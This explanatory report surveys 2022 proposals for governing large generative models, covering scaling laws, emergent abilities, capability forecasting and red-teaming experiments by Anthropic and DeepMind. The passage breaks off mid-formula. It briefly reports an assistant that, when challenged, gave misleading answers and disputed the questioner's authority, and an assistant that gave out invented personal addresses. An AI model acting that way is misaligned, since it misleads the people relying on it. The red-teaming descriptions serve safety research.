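# Proposals from around 2022 for making large generative models beneficial

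## What worried people about the generative models of 2022, and what did they propose?

A large generative model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of data, that produces new text, code, images or other content on request. By early 2022 about ten organisations had built language models at the largest scale then known, and companies were starting to put them into products. There were no agreed rules on how developers should test a model, whom they should allow to use it, or who should check that this was done properly. Researchers, companies and policy groups published many proposals to fill this gap, ranging from deliberately searching for faults before release to licences, publicly funded computers and new laws.

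### How the models work

Most of these models worked with language. To train one, a developer splits a huge body of text, much of it from the web, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this across the whole body of text. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

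Nobody has to label the data by hand, because the answers are already in the text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report with over a hundred authors, attributes much of the growth in scale to this "self-supervision", along with faster chips and the Transformer, a network design that makes good use of them. The report calls the resulting models foundation models because each is an unfinished base that others adapt. One way to adapt a model is to describe the task in the input, perhaps with a few examples. GPT-3 could do many tasks this way that nobody had specifically trained it to do or expected it to manage. The other way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data to change what it does.

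A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware, fine-tune it and pass it on. A developer can instead keep the file and offer an API, an online interface that lets outsiders send requests to the model on the developer's computers. OpenAI opened an API in June 2020 to give access to GPT-3.

### The field in early 2022

About a year after GPT-3, several companies announced similar models in quick succession. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) listed language models with 100 to 530 billion parameters from AI21 Labs in Israel; Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China; Naver in Korea; DeepMind in Britain; and Google and Microsoft (with NVIDIA) in the United States. The largest model that anyone could download for free had 20 billion. The paper's authors all worked at Anthropic, an American company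 that was also training large models. Their paper is the fullest statement from that year of why the models were hard to govern.

Each developer set its own release policy, and the policies had little in common. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, found that Meta, the volunteer group EleutherAI and the BigScience project favoured broadly open release. OpenAI offered the public only an API, Microsoft gave API access to selected academics, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models.

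OpenAI was cautious with GPT-3 partly because it feared disinformation and partly for commercial reasons, as Shevlane notes in *Structured Access* (2022). A machine that writes fluent text cheaply could fill forums with it, and the researchers McGuffie and Newhouse had already got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist. But after running its API for two years, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

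Bias was better documented, since models trained on web text reproduce the prejudices of the people who wrote it. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 snippets of web text, half of them rude or disrespectful, generated 25 continuations of each with models of several sizes, and scored the results with an automatic detector of toxic language. The toxicity scores rose steadily with model size. However, such detectors are also biased, and some rate a sentence as toxic because it mentions a minority group. The researchers also could not say how large the difference between models would seem to a human reader.

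Models also memorise some of what they train on. Other researchers had shown that prompting a language model could extract personal details, and that larger models were more vulnerable to this attack than smaller ones. Models also state falsehoods fluently. When the Anthropic team asked its own assistant, built on a 52-billion-parameter model, to say something offensive, it listed offences by earlier AI systems but got several facts wrong. When asked whether it was sure, it gave misleading answers and challenged the questioner's authority.

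Most of this evidence came from researchers demonstrating what a model could do, and little came from actual harm. The clearest failure in use that Ganguli and colleagues cite is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language soon after its launch in 2016, before anyone had built a model on GPT-3's scale. There was no long record of damage partly because little time had passed, and Bommasani and colleagues gave a reason to expect damage to spread once it came. Many products adapt the same few base models, so a flaw in one base model passes to everything built on it. Google's search engine, for example, was already using BERT, an earlier language model, as one of its signals.

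### Predictable on average, surprising in particular

Ganguli and colleagues argue that companies build and sell systems with these known faults because the models combine two properties that seem to conflict. Their average performance improves predictably with the resources spent on them, which attracts investment. But their particular abilities, inputs and outputs are unpredictable, so even the developer does not know what it is releasing.

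The predictable quantity is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. For a language model it is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Earlier experiments had found that the loss falls as a power law in compute, the computing power used in training:

L = a × C^(−b)

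Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the data. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b log C, a straight line, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same percentage. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of parameters. All three have to grow together, or the scarcest will limit the gain, and the loss can't keep falling forever because text is never wholly predictable. Within those limits, a developer can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses, and estimate what a much larger model will achieve and cost. On average, a lower loss goes with better results on many tasks.

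The Anthropic team applied this reasoning to film recommendations. The researchers gave a model a viewer's age, gender, occupation and past ratings, and had it predict how that person would rate another film from one to five. The typical error fell from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. That beat the 0.98 a program gets by predicting every film's average rating, but specialised software reached 0.82. Extending the trend, the team calculated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised software, more than four thousand times as many as GPT-3. The scaling law therefore suggested that the investment wasn't worthwhile in this case. A company can make such a forecast before it spends the money, although the exact figure deserves little trust when the extrapolation is this long.

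Ganguli and colleagues identify four features that distinguish large generative models. First, their general performance improves smoothly as they grow. Second, specific abilities can appear abruptly. Any single task covers only a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can jump while overall performance improves smoothly, much as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages. Third, their inputs are open-ended. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, but players soon found ways to make it discuss any subject they liked. Finally, their outputs are open-ended, so nobody can predict exactly what a model will produce, even when the topic is fixed.

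To show how a model might have an unwelcome ability that no one has noticed, the Anthropic researchers chose a task they thought no language model should perform, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS for this. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found the program's scores inaccurate and racially biased. The researchers turned each record into a short description of the defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal history, and then asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They put 50 examples with known outcomes before each description and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No". A second version of the description also gave the defendant's race.

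Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. To measure bias, the team used the false-positive rate, which is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the system had marked as likely to. They divided the rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants, so a ratio of 1 would mean no bias by this measure.

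| System | Accuracy | False-positive ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race left out | 63% | 1.5 |
| 52-billion-parameter model, race included | 63% | 2.21 |

When the description included race, the language model wrongly flagged Black defendants at a higher rate relative to white defendants than COMPAS did. It still wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups, 30% of Black and 12.6% of white defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The ratio of the first two figures is about 2.4, not the published 2.21, so the published numbers are slightly inconsistent.) Since the model was also less accurate overall than COMPAS, it must have missed more of the defendants who did reoffend.

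Ganguli and colleagues attach serious caveats. No single system can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, and by another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants, they found no clear trend with model size. The arrest data contain errors and biases, which make them a poor guide to what would happen in a real court, and any comparison with a proprietary program is imprecise. The experiment supports fairly well the narrower claim that a general text predictor came close to a purpose-built product at a contested task nobody had designed it for. Researchers had to look for this ability and supply fifty worked examples to find it, and the experiment did not measure how often such abilities appear in ordinary use.

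If developers cannot foresee what they are releasing, the reasons for building it have to be strong, and the paper gives three. The first is economic, since scaling laws make building a model less like speculative research and more like an engineering project with a budget. The second is scientific, since studying how such models might help in medicine, education or law requires access to one. The third is prestige, since a record-breaking model brings its developer publicity, helps with recruiting and can serve national pride.

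Three barriers stood in the way. The first was the money and expertise needed to train a large model. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train and required rare engineering skills, whereas about ten years earlier a graduate student had trained AlexNet, then among the largest AI models, on a desktop machine for a few thousand dollars. The second was safety, since nobody had a robust way to stop a model from inventing facts or making racist remarks. The third was a lack of standards, so each developer had to work out its own deployment policy with little shared knowledge of what a safe one looked like. Only the first barrier stopped anyone from building models, and it stopped universities far more than large companies.

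### What people proposed

Ganguli and colleagues ended with five interventions, each with a suggestion of who might carry it out. They presented the paper in June 2022. In the same month three companies that sold access to language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, issued a joint recommendation, reproduced in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). It has three principles:

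- **Prohibit misuse.** Providers should publish rules against uses such as spam, fraud and fake grassroots campaigns, and forbid high-risk uses such as classifying people by protected characteristics. They should enforce the rules, for instance with content filters, limits on the rate of requests, approval of applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity.
- **Mitigate unintentional harm.** They should evaluate models thoroughly, reduce bias in the training data, use human feedback to make unsafe behaviour rarer, and document the weaknesses that remain.
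- **Thoughtfully collaborate with stakeholders.** This covers diverse teams, public disclosure of lessons about safety and misuse, and decent working conditions for the people who review model outputs.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support, as did John Bansemer of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute, and Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. None of the statements included a commitment to follow the principles. Liang cautioned that the principles took the developers' point of view and that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The day after publication, the technology news site VentureBeat called the recommendations rather abstract and noted that nobody could enforce them, even against the companies that had signed. It suggested that the signatories might be preparing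 for the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft.

The companies had written from experience with APIs, and Shevlane gave a general theory of that arrangement, called structured access, in which people can use a model without getting the means to copy or change it. Liang and colleagues were more concerned with who should decide on a release policy than with which policy was right, and proposed a review board. For developers who wanted to share their models openly, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) recommended licences that forbid listed uses, because a licence, unlike an ethical guideline, can be enforced in court. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018. Bommasani and colleagues wanted legal standards for uses on which people's lives or chances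 depend, such as medical diagnosis, hiring and lending, and the European Commission had already proposed legislation on "high risk" systems.

| Proposal | Made by | Who would have to act | At what point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the gap in computing power between companies and universities | Ganguli and colleagues | Governments, universities | Before training, and in later research |
| Improve and share knowledge of red teaming (trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find faults) | Ganguli and colleagues | Developers | Before release |
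| Try out new forms of oversight and government intervention | Ganguli and colleagues | Developers, industry bodies, governments | At the decision to release, and during use |
| Build better tools for evaluation | Ganguli and colleagues | Research funders, companies, independent laboratories | Once a model exists |
| Study abrupt jumps in ability | Ganguli and colleagues | Researchers | Across successive models, ahead of the next |
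| Joint recommendation on deployment | Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs | Providers of language models | From choice of training data to use by customers |
| Structured access | Shevlane | Developers, possibly under regulation | At release, and for as long as the service runs |
| Review board for researchers' access | Liang and colleagues | Developers, outside researchers, board members | When a researcher asks for access |
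| Behavioural-use licences | Contractor and colleagues | Developers as licensors, then courts | At release, with enforcement afterwards |
| Legal duties | Bommasani and colleagues; the European Commission | Legislators and regulators | Before and during high-stakes use |

### Whether to build them at all

Nearly everything in the table concerns what to do about a model that somebody is going to train anyway. A year earlier, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) had asked whether ever larger language models were inevitable or necessary. According to *Stochastic Parrots*, a Science for the People article sympathetic to the authors, Google fired Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, after she refused to take her name off the paper.

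Part of the argument is about environmental harm and who suffers it. The paper cites an estimate that developing one translation model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when the average person is responsible for about five a year. That figure includes an automated search over many network designs and is far more than a normal training run emits. A single training run of BERT took roughly as much energy as a flight across America. The concern about fairness doesn't depend on the exact number, though. People in the Maldives may lose their country to rising seas, and nobody was building large models for their language, Dhivehi.

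Bender and colleagues also had a more basic objection to the data, which collecting more of it would not fix. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filters can make the problem worse. The makers of one widely used dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, and so also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another. Once a dataset is too large to document, nobody can trace a harm back to its source. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget could cover.

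"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models do not understand anything. It described such a model as a "stochastic parrot" that strings together forms of words according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. On this view, efforts to beat tests of understanding by making models larger were largely misdirected. This part of the case has held up least well, since larger models went on to do much more than pass language tests. But the points about cost, documentation and bias do not depend on it, and neither does the worry about accountability. People read fluent text as if a person were responsible for it. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and the fluency of the translation hid the mistake.

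"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended planning before committing to a system. A team would imagine that its project had failed and work back to the causes (a "pre-mortem"), consult the people the system might hurt, count energy use as part of a model's performance, and research methods that need less data. The paper did not rule out every large model. Better speech recognition, for instance, helps deaf people. If it required large language models, the proposal was to look for ways to keep that use while limiting others, perhaps through regulation or by marking synthetic text so that software could detect it.

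In a short section on "when not to build", Bommasani and colleagues argue that people have reason to refuse work they cannot endorse, and that it matters morally who builds a model, even if another developer would otherwise build it, perhaps worse. They concede that this does not settle the practical problem. Once a single company goes ahead, the others lose by holding back, so restraint has to be collective, and AI research had no equivalent of the professional oaths, ethics reviews and drug regulators that medicine relies on. That seems right, and it also explains why the dissent had so little influence, since it was addressed mainly to researchers while competing companies made the decisions.

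The proposals of 2022 took that competition as their starting point. Ganguli and colleagues predicted that more and more organisations would build ever larger models over the next few years, and said that any remedy had to begin from that situation. They cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and thanked Gebru for comments on a draft, but explicitly set aside the environmental costs of training, the labour of the people who label data and the ethics of the hardware supply chain. One of their remedies would give more people access to large-scale computing. They granted that this could add to some risks, but judged the increase small compared with what industry was already doing. Their call for new forms of governance comes closest to addressing the pace of development, since it aims to change companies' incentives, but their examples concern deployment and oversight rather than limits on size.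 The joint recommendation does not address whether to train a model. Shevlane, and Contractor and colleagues, begin at the point where a developer already has something to share. The board that Liang and colleagues designed could have advised a developer to refuse a researcher's request for access, but the developer could have ignored the advice, and the board would have had no say in whether training went ahead.

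## Can new abilities be predicted before a model is trained?

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues proposed five interventions, including research into abrupt jumps in ability. A developer that knew its next model would be able to write working malware, for example, could build filters or restrict access before training finished. Without a forecast, the developer has to discover the ability by testing the finished model, and users may discover it first. Ganguli and colleagues suggested using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, to understand the jumps. Most progress since then has come from fitting curves to the scores of existing models.

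### What the scaling law forecasts

In the scaling law L = a × C^(−b), the exponent b determines how quickly the loss L falls as the training compute C grows. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%, and halving it takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. But the values of a and b hold only for a particular network design, training method and mix of data. A better method lowers the curve, so the same compute gives a lower loss. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models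 Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Outsiders had assumed far more because they underestimated how much the algorithms had improved.

### Three jumps

Researchers cannot tell from a forecast of a model's loss which tasks the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew.

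| Models | Task | Score of smaller models | Score of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Adding three-digit numbers | Under 1% below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| DeepMind's Gopher | MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding | Under 30% below 6 billion (guessing gives 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
| Google's program synthesis models | Writing programs that solve a set problem | 6% at 68 billion | 13% at 138 billion |

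Some of the examples are stronger than others. The Gopher comparison sets models below 6 billion parameters against one more than forty times larger, so it can't show whether the score jumped or rose steadily in between. Google's models barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then more than doubled their score when their size next doubled, but they still failed most of the time. GPT-3's addition is the most striking case, because the smaller models' results gave little reason to expect that the largest one could add.

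Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody can predict it just by extending the smaller models' scores. Their list included unscrambling words and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. It also included ways of using a model, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, which helped large models with arithmetic problems but did little for small ones.

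### Did the scoring create the jumps?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns a point only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability p^5. At p = 50% the score is 3%, at 70% it is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces a score that stays close to zero at first and then rises sharply.

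The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's jump look less strange. If each sum had a three-digit answer and the errors were independent, a score of 1% would mean getting about 22% of digits right, 8% would mean 43%, and 80% would mean 93%. Accuracy per digit would still have improved a lot, but from about 22% rather than from near zero.

Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, small models were right more often than chance, but still too rarely for a short test to detect. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks from which many of the claimed abilities came, and found that over 92% of the claims there relied on two scoring rules. One gave credit only for an exact match. The other gave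 a point only when the model assigned the correct option a higher probability than all the others, which hides any earlier rise in that probability. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

Wei and his co-authors had already raised this possibility. On several tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved while scores were still near chance. Both groups therefore accepted that something measurable can change before an ability appears, and they disagreed mainly about whether the later jump should be called a surprise.

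For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a person following instructions for a dangerous procedure may need every step to be right. The jump in this score also gets steeper as the task gets longer. In a 100-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 37% to 90%. A developer could in principle predict this by tracking per-token accuracy, but a small error in that forecast becomes a large error in the result. If accuracy reached 99.5% instead of a forecast 99.9%, the chance of a perfect answer would be only 61%.

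Real errors aren't independent either, since one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and a capable model may notice and correct its own mistakes. Most importantly, somebody has to think of a task and write down correct answers before anyone can track progress on it. The metric argument therefore explains jumps on known tests well, but it helps much less with abilities that nobody thought to measure, such as the reoffending predictions that the Anthropic team had to search for.

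### Forecasts of test scores

Developers have since forecast some scores quite accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a close forecast of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. But the report also discusses a task on which earlier models had got worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

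Meta used a two-step method to predict the performance of its Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its researchers first used small models to predict the probability a larger one would give to the correct answers on a test of school science questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts this probability into the share of questions answered correctly. The first step addresses the problem Schaeffer and his co-authors had identified, because the probability improves even while the score is flat. The extrapolation covered a ten-thousandfold range of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's score. However, any error in the first step carries over into the second.

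Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models for this purpose. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a cheaper method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). Using about a hundred public models, they showed that a few underlying measures of ability account for most of the differences in the models' test scores. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, but once the researchers allowed for this, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own, from its results on simpler tests. Because this prediction required GPT-4's own test results, it could help a developer decide how to release a model but not whether to train it.

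Another approach is to fine-tune small models on the task being predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the ability appear at a smaller model size. They measured how that size changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, and in some cases could use this to predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. This gives limited warning, because developers may increase compute by much more than that between generations.

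All these methods predict average performance on a fixed test. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for a research field devoted to such forecasts, explains why an average may not be enough. Its example is six hypothetical driving systems that each perform acceptably 62.5% of the time. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can tell when to avoid them. Others have the same average but fail in no simple pattern, so a passenger can't tell when to avoid them.

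### Trends across the whole field

Forecasters can also extend a trend across many models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first estimated that this doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, the doubling time for more recent models was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach 11-hour tasks after two years at the old rate and 100-hour tasks at the new rate.

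Even a steady trend would be hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of a rapid rise in the time horizon may come from models passing through this range.

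Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found that progress sped up around the time that "reasoning" models arrived. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. One measure, based on a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions. A forecast therefore depends partly on what developers choose to train for, which a curve fitted to past models doesn't capture.

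### The pretraining record of 2026

Developers usually keep the loss of their models secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published it for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He called it log-perplexity and proposed it as a common measure on which developers could base safety standards. The calculation uses natural logarithms, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), so a value of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

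According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had held back from training, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. METR's range for this ratio is four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

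Such a break is hard to explain by extra compute alone. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, lowering the loss from 0.9 by 0.022 takes about 1.6 times the compute, while lowering it by 0.156 takes about 45 times. The real exponent may well be different, and OpenAI's chart shows dates instead of compute, so outsiders can't separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods.

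One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Anthropic's record gives this some support. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear, which METR thinks may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If gw is right, the steep slope may not last.

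The measurements could also be misleading. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that largely welcomes the data, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some early progress and made the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits the test sample is small.

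Even an accurate loss curve leaves much of a model's ability unexplained. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Faisal reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
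| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, and the large differences between them come mainly from reinforcement learning and other later training. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

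According to Techkoll, the break in the loss also has no matching break in the capability indices of Epoch and METR. In a preliminary note, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long output, for example by reasoning at length, and that improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes.

Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying of the OpenAI record that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki did predict "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but a safety team can't build a defence against them without knowing what they are.

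### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research was meant to explain why an ability appears, which the curves don't show. Its clearest successes concern jumps during the training of a single model. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied one in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Early in training, language models suddenly become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. At the same time, they form induction heads, small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers changed the design of small models in ways that shifted when induction heads formed, the jump shifted too, which is strong evidence that the heads cause the improvement.

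Neel Nanda and colleagues came closer to an early warning in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). "Grokking" is a delayed jump in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to solve new ones. Nanda's team trained a tiny network to add numbers that return to zero after 112, as on a clock. They worked out the method it had learned, which uses sines and cosines, and measured how much of that method was present at each stage of training. The method formed gradually, starting well before the network's answers to new problems improved.

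However, the team could build this measure only because it had already analysed the trained network and knew which ability to look for and which frequencies the network used. A developer planning a larger language model knows neither, and the model may combine thousands of mechanisms far harder to identify than clock arithmetic. Interpretability research has shown that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual, visible cause, but developers have still based their forecasts on losses and test scores.

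## Can red teaming find harms before release?

Developers can rarely forecast which abilities a new model will have, so somebody has to search the finished model for them. Red teamers do this by trying to make it behave badly. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which planners tried to anticipate Soviet threats by thinking like an opponent. Computer security companies adopted the idea, and many firms now pay specialists to break into their networks before criminals do. It is clear whether a break-in has worked, but someone has to judge whether a generative model's reply is harmful, and people often disagree.

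### How developers run it

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the company's usual procedure. Staff decide which harms to look for, who might cause them and who would suffer, then recruit testers to match. For GPT-4, the company gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it focused more on disinformation and biased pictures. Testers record each prompt and reply, the kind of harm, how serious it is and why they think so. Staff then change the model or the filters around it and test again. They can also turn successful attacks into an automatic test for later versions.

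Red teaming a version without safeguards shows the underlying risks early, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. Only the released product has every safeguard in place, so red teaming the complete system can only happen after users have access.

In February 2022 red teaming hardly existed for language models. Ganguli and colleagues proposed that developers set up internal red teams and publish their methods, data and policy choices. They thought a market in paid red teaming might follow, though perhaps only after more research. They also suggested automated attacks to supplement the human ones, and bug bounties, which are prizes for outsiders who can show a repeatable way to break a system. Anthropic and DeepMind each ran an experiment that year, and between them they tried much of this list.

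### 39,000 attacks by people

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 American crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something bad. Each attempt was a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At every turn the assistant generated two replies and the worker picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to catch a bad reply and gave Anthropic pairs to train a second model on, which scores how harmless a reply is. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

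The workers did not know which assistant they had. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four versions of each:

| Version | Safety treatment | Effect of size on the harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None, only one sample conversation to set the format | Little change |
| Prompted | Fourteen sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Little change |
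| Rejection sampling | The model writes 16 replies and the scoring model passes on the two least harmful | Little change, but the hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning | Training rewards the model for replies that the scoring model prefers | Larger models were harder to attack |

The last row became the paper's best-known result, but it needs caution because the scoring model used to measure success had also supplied the reward for training the reinforcement-learning models. The workers' own ratings, which did not have this problem, showed no clear trend with model size. Rejection sampling did well on both measures, but apparently because it made the assistant evasive.

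The results for the prompted models are the better argument for red teaming. The sample conversations had seemed to make models much less toxic in earlier work with a fixed set of prompts, but they made almost no difference when people could change their approach mid-conversation.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks successful. The most common targets were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent conduct such as lying and cheating. Of these, attacks of the last kind succeeded relatively often, perhaps because the harm was subtler. Another 916 attacks sought personal information, and at least some of the addresses the assistant gave out were invented.

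To check the ratings, three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts. Their agreement with the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. If 35% of attacks count as successes, two people guessing at random at that rate would agree 54% of the time. A score of 0.49 would then mean that the reviewers and the worker agreed about 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the verdicts would depend on who read the transcript.

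### A model that attacks a model

The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 an attack. DeepMind tried a cheaper method, which Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One copy of the company's largest Gopher model wrote questions, and a chatbot built on the same model answered them. A smaller model then estimated the probability that each answer was offensive.

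The simplest version had Gopher continue a list of questions one might ask someone. It produced half a million questions, and 18,444 of the answers to them (3.7%) counted as offensive. Few of the questions were themselves offensive, so an ordinary user might well have asked them.

The researchers then trained the questioner by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = −log(1 − r)

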